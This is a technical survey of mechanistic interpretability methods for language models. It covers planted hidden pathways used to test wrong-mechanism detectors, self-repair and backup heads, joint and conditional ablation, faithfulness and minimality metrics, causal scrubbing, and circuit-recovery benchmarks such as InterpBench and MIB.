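In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways of telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Nobody knows which interventions on a normal model succeed for the wrong reason, so the researchers planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has units that become active only above a threshold, set higher than any value reached on the benchmark prompts. The model's decisions on those prompts therefore stay the same, but an intervention can push a unit over its threshold. To check whether a successful intervention depended on the pathway, they switched the pathway off and looked at whether the answer changed back.

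The most obvious detector is the distance between the patched state and the nearest normal states. Liu and Chen scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above another success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which call for "he" or "she", this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46. It did not exceed 0.62 on any task. The interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to normal states than the others.

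Other distance measures were inconsistent in Liu and Chen's tests. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which normal states vary little, scored as high as 0.82 for one kind of pathway in GPT-2 and as low as 0.32 for another test in Qwen. Nadaf (2026) uses this measure in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. The library classifies a patched state as harmful if it is far from normal and has a large effect.

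Their own detector looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes in normal runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run, forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and calculate:

score = (logit difference before clamping − logit difference after clamping) / typical normal logit difference

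Here a positive logit difference favours the answer that the patched run gave. Suppose the typical difference is 4.0, the patched run has a difference of 3.0, and clamping lowers it to 0.6. The score is (3.0 − 0.6) / 4.0 = 0.6, which means that unusual activity contributed 60% of a typical difference to the patched run's result.

This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. These high scores are partly by design, because clamping a new, normally silent unit is almost the same as switching off the pathway. A harder test used pathways that kept every neuron within its range and made only the combination unusual, like the point (0.9, 0.9). On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing each layer's activity with similar normal runs before clamping raised the score to at least 0.73 on both Pythia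 models, but it stayed near 0.5 for the gender task in Qwen. No detector yet works reliably on pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their margin from a planted pathway. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this to under 5%. The researchers had given the pathways strong effects, so the high figures show that DAS will use a hidden route if one is available, but not how often ordinary models have one.

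In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons being active outside their normal ranges. In Qwen, the researchers blocked DAS from using the directions that normally carry a subject's number. DAS still found successful interventions at the last token, and about 30% of them relied on out-of-range activity.

The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't necessarily conflict with the 4,300 sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect that the whole state didn't produce. Those effects ran mostly through attention, and changing where a head attends need not push any MLP neuron out of its normal range, so Liu and Chen's check could easily miss them.

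### Comparing with a random change of the same size

A part of a network may also seem important just because any disturbance there does damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this for mean ablation, which adds a perturbation to a block's output x:

perturbation = average output − x

They kept the numbers in this perturbation but shuffled which channel each one belonged to. For example, (3, −1, 0.5) might become (0.5, 3, −1), which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. In a second version they flipped some of the signs. The difference in damage between the real and the shuffled perturbation shows how much the block's content matters:

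content effect = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real one

One test of this used image classifiers and 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, but shuffled perturbations did almost as much damage. The average difference between the two, the content effect, had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two classifiers that use only attention, the content effect reached 4.2 and 1.0 points for some blocks, so the test can detect such effects. Part of the contrast arises because removing a MambaVision block does so little damage. Relative to that damage, MambaVision's content effects were similar to those of Swin-T, one of the two attention-only models.

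A similar control should work for language models, which Kousar and Zia didn't test. It would be most useful for ablation and steering, where a large disturbance can damage the output in many ways. It is a much weaker test of DAS, which searches for directions with unusually strong effects. In Arora and colleagues' grammar comparison, DAS far outscored a random direction, but its lead over other methods was still partly inflated.

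### Four checks, in order

1. **Compare with the whole state.** Patch the entire state at the same site, using the same pairs and the same output measure. If this has no effect, even together with another part of the sentence, the learned direction isn't evidence that the model uses that site. For a direction inside an MLP block, also remove the part that the block's output weights ignore and see whether the effect survives.
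2. **Compare with random changes of equal size.** Measure the length of the edit for each input, then apply several random edits of that length at the same place. If they change the output about as much, the site is probably just fragile. Using several draws is important because Kousar and Zia found that the damage to a single block varied from one shuffle to another.
3. **Measure the distance from normal activations.** Compare the patched state with normal states that lead to the same answer. A large distance is a reason to clamp the later neurons and see whether the answer holds. A small distance doesn't clear the intervention, so an important claim needs the clamping test either way.
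4. **Test on held-out pairs.** Use new names and new sentence templates, since Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when its training data contain few names. Repeat the comparison with the whole state on these pairs and report the size of the effect as well as the accuracy. In 317 of the cases where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an inflated effect, the learned direction and the whole state both got every test pair right, so accuracy alone would have hidden the difference.

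## Finding components that single interventions miss

Comparing a learned effect with whole-state patching can expose a false positive, but it can't recover a component that never showed an effect. Some components that a model uses show little or no effect when researchers test them one at a time, even with exact patching, which has no gradient error. This can happen when another component does the same job, or when a component's effects along two routes cancel out.

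### Redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Removing one throw at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when an effect has two or more causes that are each enough to produce it alone.

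In preemption, one cause acts and stops the other from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it first, Billy's has no bottle left to hit. Billy's rock is like a backup component in a network, which contributes only when the main component is missing.

An OR gate is a simple case of overdetermination, since removing one of its two active inputs changes nothing. Single tests can miss preemption too. In an invented circuit, A outputs 1, B outputs 1 − A, and the score is their sum:

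| Run | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row shows that the model needs at least one of the two components. Ablating A alone has no effect because the backup replaces it perfectly. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main component in a case of preemption, but that is true only if the backup replaces it imperfectly.

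Redundancy in real networks is usually partial. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose activation levels off. Removing either one lowers the third's activation only a little, so a cut-off for "important" effects discards both. As of 2024, preemption had been documented, but he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He also argues against accepting a small loss of recall, because a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single interventions would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

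### Why effects need not chain

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller gives the example of a hiker on a mountain. A boulder rolls towards her (A), so she ducks (B), and she survives (C) because she ducked. But the boulder didn't cause her to survive, since she would also have lived if it had never moved.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that B copies A's value, and that:

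logit difference = 3 + 2 × B − 2 × A

When A is 1, B is also 1 and the logit difference is 3. Removing B alone lowers the logit difference to 1, so B affects the output. Removing A sets both to 0 but leaves the logit difference at 3, so A appears irrelevant even though it determines B. A search that keeps only components whose removal changes the output would keep B but drop A, leaving B's value unexplained.

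If A affects B and B affects C, A also affects C when B lies on every route from A to C and A can set B to any of its possible values. Mueller considers these conditions unlikely to hold for neurons, attention heads or dictionary features, because information can usually bypass them, though not the whole residual stream.

One remedy is to measure the effect on B instead of the final output. In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a circuit of dictionary features for continuing numbered lists. It included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output measure and found features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may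 only reflect the texts in the sample. Searching this way for every intermediate component would quickly produce a circuit too large to understand.

### How large and how common self-repair is

The best-known case of preemption comes from the IOI task. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged model, they then found the eight backup heads in their circuit. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject's name.

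Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and might encourage spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely answer with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers may also depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less.

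Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely, even for the same head on different tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

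Part of this repair doesn't come from a backup component at all. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If r is the factor before the ablation divided by the factor after it, then for a head in the last layer:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

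If the original logit is 15, r is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, r was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

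Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two heads that lower the correct name's logit account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. These heads suppress a name that earlier components have promoted, so removing the name movers also weakens the suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew, and the suppression had fallen almost to zero by the tenth.

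Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They describe each downstream unit's response by a straight line:

response = own effect + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the intervention on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope, the same with or without an ablation. On a fact-judging task, 68 of the 81 downstream directions identified in four models followed this rule. On this account, much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already active in the intact model. These would be easier to find than a dormant backup, because varying the signal slightly should reveal them. The evidence comes from one task, so it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

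### Interactions hidden in a single score

Redundancy also affects the scores of components that single patching does detect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities. With both effects signed so that a helpful component scores above zero, the gap between them is an interaction effect, which measures how much a component's influence depends on the rest of the model:

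interaction = effect under noising − effect under denoising

One experiment tested every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a sentence containing three unrelated names. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Because of this interaction of −2.28, the head ranked first under denoising but twelfth under noising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

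Nine heads help detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine were in the top 26 under noising, but only one was under denoising. Restoring such a head does little if the corrupted sentence has no repeated name and the heads that use its signal are also corrupted. Testing in both directions therefore finds heads that either direction alone would miss, but it takes about twice as many runs. Mueller recommends a broader version that doesn't require minimal pairs, in which researchers ablate a component where it is active and inject high activations where it isn't.

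The size of the interaction depends on how far the new input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. It is close to zero when the two inputs are very similar. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with unrelated names, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Rankings that agree closely can still miss components. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, noising ranked all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, outside the top 26.

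For two components, or two groups, a similar formula applies under noising:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction between A and B

A positive interaction means that B matters more once A is removed, as it would for a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this to check the eight backup heads. After they ablated the name movers, one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they seem to be weaker name movers rather than backups. Wang and colleagues had selected the eight heads by their direct influence after the ablation, without requiring that it had grown.

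One of those three, head 10 in layer 10, behaved like a main name mover after Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for three epochs in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. Its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. This is consistent with the head having already done a weak version of the same job before fine-tuning.

### Joint and conditional ablation

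Joint ablation removes several components together and compares the damage with the sum of their separate effects. It can detect both kinds of redundancy, but the number of sets to test grows quickly with the number of components.

| Sets to test | Number for n components | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| One component | n | 144 |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 |
| Every group of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 487,344 |
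| Every group of four | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | 17,178,876 |

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Even testing every pair may not be enough, because revealing a head that backs up all three name movers means removing it and those three heads together.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise: remove the component with the largest effect, test all the others again, and repeat. Choosing ten of 144 heads this way takes 1,395 tests. With perfect redundancy, however, the first round gives no guidance because removing any one component has no effect. The results can also be hard to interpret. The sets of heads that Wang and colleagues found by greedy search usually had no clear common function.

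Conditional ablation avoids most of the combinations by starting from a set of components that the researcher already knows. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, scores each remaining component by how much its effect grows after that set is gone:

score = size of effect with the known set removed − size of effect with the known set intact

The size is an average squared change in the logits, weighted towards probable tokens. In the invented circuit, B would score above zero once A was the known set. With the three name movers as the known set, the method needs two reference runs and two runs for each of the other 141 heads, or 284 runs per prompt. It doesn't need gradients or a label for the right answer.

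The score ranked a random one of the eight documented backup heads above a random other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Using only the effects measured after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that had been important all along also ranked highly. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage and depth. Removing one of those groups instead of the name movers lowered the probability to 0.40 on average, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

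These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Wang and colleagues had found the eight heads by removing the same three name movers. A test that doesn't rely on their list is more informative. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs, which prevented them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The documented list may therefore omit heads that contribute to the repair.

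They also measured incompleteness, here the gap between how much the full model and a circuit change when both lose the three name movers:

incompleteness = |fall in the full model's logit difference − fall in the circuit's|

The circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30. Each score covers only one removal, so we can't compare these scores with the worst case of 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found by searching many removals.

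The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of the 12 test cases, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by the method completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than random heads did, but in three of them, adding the next-best induction heads did at least as well.

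### Freezing later components and searching again

If researchers ablate a component and freeze everything after it at its clean value, no later component can compensate, so the result is the component's direct effect. This reveals main components whose loss the model would otherwise repair, but it leaves out any useful contribution they make through later components. Freezing a single candidate after removing the main component, as in the test above, instead measures how much of the repair goes through that candidate. It takes one extra run per candidate.

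Freezing the normalisation factors also helps separate real backups from rescaling. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing them raised the backup-detection score from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

A narrower intervention can miss the repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, fully removing the retrieval heads made backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to selected later heads left the backups' contribution almost unchanged or slightly lower. Path patching along those connections alone would have missed the backup response.

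A researcher who has no candidate in mind can remove a whole circuit and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) does this for a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a living thing, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a non-living one, such as "storm". The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and kept the smallest in each that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and about 7% to 13% in the other models.

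They then deleted each circuit's edges and repeated the search on what remained. No circuit of any size they tested recovered more than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a compact backup that the same search could have found. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might still be spread over many edges, or appear only with other data or another objective.

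The second search could also miss a backup that depends on the deleted edges. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important edges, and that block mainly prepared information for later layers. If the deleted edges include the main route by which information about the verb enters the model, a later backup would not receive the information it needs. Deleting only the later parts of the circuit would test for such a backup more directly. This would require another full search for each part deleted, though with EAP-IG that takes far less computation than testing every pair of edges.

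### When a larger set adds only bystanders

Adding components can make a circuit look more complete without identifying the missing mechanism. In the IOI test, adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removing the name movers lowered incompleteness to 0.18, compared with 0.24 for heads chosen by how much their effects grew. But removing the heads with the largest effects along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the heads chosen by growth. Many of the heads with large effects probably perform general functions that the IOI task also depends on.

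Adding components to a set improves recall when they matter more after a specific removal than after other removals of similar size, and when freezing them weakens the repair on new prompts. If their effects are no larger than those of random components, or vanish once the normalisation is frozen, they are more likely to be incidental. The results of these tests also depend on which other components have been removed. Wang and colleagues showed that each of their 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once they had removed a suitable set of others. This set could differ for each head, so a head that only just passes may contribute little in the intact model.

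Removing more components doesn't necessarily make the test stricter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered it less (3.68) than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (about 4.75). The 118 heads clearly influence the answer as a group, but neither measurement of their combined effect shows which of them belong in the circuit.

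## Scoring the result and testing it on other inputs

A search produces a set of heads, blocks or edges, and joint or conditional ablation may add more. The researcher then has to evaluate the whole set, including on inputs not used to find it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be an output measure such as the average logit difference. F(model) is its normal value, F(circuit) is its value when everything outside the circuit takes a replacement value, and F(nothing) is its value when the circuit takes replacement values too. Then:

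faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))

Suppose the full model scores 3.6, the circuit scores 3.2, and the model with everything replaced scores 0.4. The faithfulness is (3.2 − 0.4) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 2.8 / 3.2, or 0.875. The formula subtracts 0.4 from both scores because that much remains without the circuit. Without this subtraction, the result would be 0.89. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the right answer's logit.

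Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the model:

incompleteness for K = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

In another invented case, removing the heads that copy the name lowers the model's score from 3.6 to 3.4 but the circuit's score from 3.2 to 0.9. The incompleteness is 2.5, which suggests that the circuit lacks the backup heads. A complete circuit would have low incompleteness for every set K of removed heads. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers test random subsets or search for ones with high incompleteness.

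A circuit is minimal if every component in it matters at least some of the time. For each component v, there should be some set K for which this difference is large:

contribution of v = |F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

The definition includes K so that backup heads can count.

Minimality also comes in different strengths. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four, which work with any pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, and illustrates them with a small network that has two inputs and six parts. Part 1 copies the second input, parts 2 and 3 copy the first, parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1, so its output equals the second input.

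| Grade | Requirement | Circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts makes the circuit fail | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it fail | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts makes it fail | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The whole network counts as quasi-minimal even though part 6 does nothing. The locally minimal circuit contains two unnecessary parts, because removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves part 1, which works alone. The subset-minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts, but it shares no parts with the smallest circuit. Each of these two circuits would have zero precision and recall if scored against the other, although both reproduce the network exactly.

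A single greedy pass, like ACDC's, tests each component once and guarantees only that at least one circuit visited during the search is quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until removing any single component would make the circuit unfaithful gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. The small network doesn't have this property, because part 1 is faithful alone but adding part 2 makes the circuit unfaithful.

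### Why high faithfulness doesn't establish precision

The full model has a faithfulness of 1, so a researcher can reach any target by adding enough components. The formula doesn't penalize bystanders, so adding ten idle heads to the circuit in the first example would lower its precision but leave its faithfulness at 0.875.

Khadka adds three checks to faithfulness. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, a random set of the same number of edges should be unfaithful, and the circuit should contain the components that earlier studies identified. One of his test behaviours is a simple syllogism, in which the prompt states that A is true and that B matches A, and GPT-2 small has to complete "Statement B is". His pruning policy was not trained on this behaviour, but it returned a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826. The circuit passed the first two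 checks and contained all five known components.

After a short period of further training, the policy found a circuit with 290 edges and a higher faithfulness of 0.920. Most of the original 1,175 edges were probably unnecessary, but none of the checks had revealed this. A random set of edges is likely to leave out an essential one, but a circuit that includes the essential edges passes easily even with hundreds of unnecessary ones.

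### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components matter, but a finished explanation also says what they do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test all of an explanation's claims together:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph of intermediate quantities, and state which components compute each one.
2. Choose a base input and start at the output.
3. For each component in the hypothesis, draw another input on which its quantity has the same value, and use the component's activation from that input.
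4. Give every component outside the hypothesis an activation from an unrelated input.
5. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds each component, back to the input, and compare the model's average performance with its normal performance.

If a hypothesis is right, scrubbing changes only things that don't matter, so performance should hardly fall. Suppose we hypothesize that the four heads in layers 7 and 8 of the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. We could then replace their outputs with outputs from any sentence in which the repeated name has the same position. When Wang and colleagues made essentially this replacement, the logit difference fell by almost a third. The hypothesis is therefore right that the heads matter but wrong about what they pass on. An ordinary faithfulness test wouldn't have revealed this error, because it leaves the heads' outputs as they are.

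Scrubbing can't detect a hypothesis that is too vague. A hypothesis that every component matters and depends on every detail of its input allows no replacements, so it always passes. Errors can also cancel in the average, for example when the hypothesis leaves out one component that helps the answer and another that harms it.

### Models with known circuits

Researchers don't need a hand-built reference set if they build the model from a program. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program determines which components take part, so researchers can calculate precision and recall directly.

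Tracr's models differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share the same directions. They therefore use each Tracr model as a template for training a new transformer, with three rewards:

- The new model should give the right output when nobody intervenes.
- If a component stands for a step of the program, patching it should have the same effect as changing that step.
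- Patching any other component should leave the output unchanged.

An earlier training method lacked the third reward. Gupta and colleagues found that a model trained this way can pass every test on the assigned components even when other components also affect its answers. They trained their own models until both kinds of patch gave the right result in every validation test. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 85 models based on RASP programs and one based on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

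InterpBench's models resemble normally trained transformers more than Tracr's do. In the paper's example, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained transformer. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and ablated the components it rejected. Across ACDC's thresholds, the InterpBench models' accuracy after ablation tracked that of normally trained models more closely than the Tracr models' accuracy did.

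But the models are very small, and each performs a single task. They also lack normalisation layers, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, so they can't show the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. That is reasonable for most failures, but a method might fail because of something peculiar to these models.

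Even when the circuit is known, ablation results depend on the replacement value. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, components outside it did too. The training lets those other components add a constant that the model's output depends on, and zeroing them removes it.

### Which search methods recover known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of their models. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, an early learned-mask method, when the masks applied to whole components. In that comparison, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons against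 hand-built circuits had found little difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing.

EAP did poorly. The researchers found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained them to perfection. If so, the poor result is due more to these models than to EAP.

Tan and colleagues extended the benchmark in 2026. They took 84 of the InterpBench models and added eight based on programs from the TracrBench collection. They had tried 30 programs, but most of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. They used only 41 of the 92 models, mainly because many of the others had the same circuit as a model they kept. They used 25 for training and choosing settings and 16 for testing. The largest test model has 1,520 edges.

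Their own method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a neural network on models with known circuits to predict which edges of a new model belong to its circuit. The table compares it with existing methods when each could select no more edges than the true circuit contains. The figures are medians over the 16 test models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 |
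| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods missed about 40% of the true edges in these small, clean models. EAP did much better here than in the earlier comparison. One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues used the validation data to decide, for each method, whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores and how to build a circuit from the ranking.

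Allowing more edges raises recall at the expense of precision, as the results for EAP-IG show:

| Share of the model's edges allowed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The median true circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. In circuits about twice that size, EAP-IG found every true edge in the median model, but about 70% of the edges it selected were false. This might be acceptable to someone who needs all of the mechanism, but probably not to someone who wants to explain it.

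The ranking score can hide these errors. Suppose 57 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 47 false edges above all of them. A random true edge ranks above a random false one 95% of the time, so the method's ranking score is 0.95. But only 10 of its top 57 edges are true, so its precision is 0.18. Graph Circuit Learning had a median ranking score of 0.946 but a precision of 0.53.

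Small changes in how researchers compute the ranking score also change how the methods rank. Tan and colleagues adapted PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score edges separately for each model. It scored 0.950 when they evaluated circuits at ten fixed sizes, slightly ahead of Graph Circuit Learning, but fell well behind with a score of 0.887 when they used every possible cut-off.

### Scoring across circuit sizes

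*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark whose causal-variable track compared DAS with other ways of isolating a concept, also has a track for circuits. It doesn't require known circuits for ordinary models. Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. It then calculates two areas:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
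- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a line at 1. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD differ when faithfulness rises above 1. In an invented comparison at three circuit sizes, two methods both have a faithfulness of 0.6 with 10% of the edges and 1.0 with all of them. With 50%, one has 0.8 and the other 1.2. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.73 for the first method and 0.91 for the second. Both have a CMD of 0.17, because 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from 1. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help with the task, while CMD suits a search for all the components that affect the model's behaviour, including those that make its answer worse.

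Neither measure requires choosing a single circuit size, but both give large circuits a lot of weight. On a linear size scale, circuits with more than 50% of the edges contribute half of the total area, and those with less than 10% contribute only a tenth. A researcher looking for a small circuit should check the left end of the curve.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG was the best method on average in *MIB*'s original comparison. Entrants in the later shared task improved on the original results by combining methods. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues averaged the edge scores of different methods and also used EAP-IG's scores as a starting point for training masks.

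Tan and colleagues applied the same measures to their 16 models. The true circuits of these models are known, so the results show how well the areas reflect them. ACDC had the lowest average CMD, at 0.043, followed by Subnetwork Probing on edges at 0.047. EAP did much worse, at 0.168, although it found more of the true edges than Subnetwork Probing, and with higher precision. Subnetwork Probing trains its masks to preserve the model's behaviour, which is what CMD measures, so a low CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

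### How the ablation changes the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that the faithfulness scores of published circuits could change substantially with details that papers often treated as minor, including whether researchers ablated components or edges, which replacement value they used, and whether they treated token positions separately. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

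In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, between *source-level* and *edge-level* evaluation. If a component has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, source-level evaluation keeps the normal values on all its outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps normal values only on the edges in the circuit. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three, source-level evaluation also preserves the other 197.

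In their main task, copying, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and then has to predict the target. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in Pythia's training data and added a control condition that followed the natural frequencies. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

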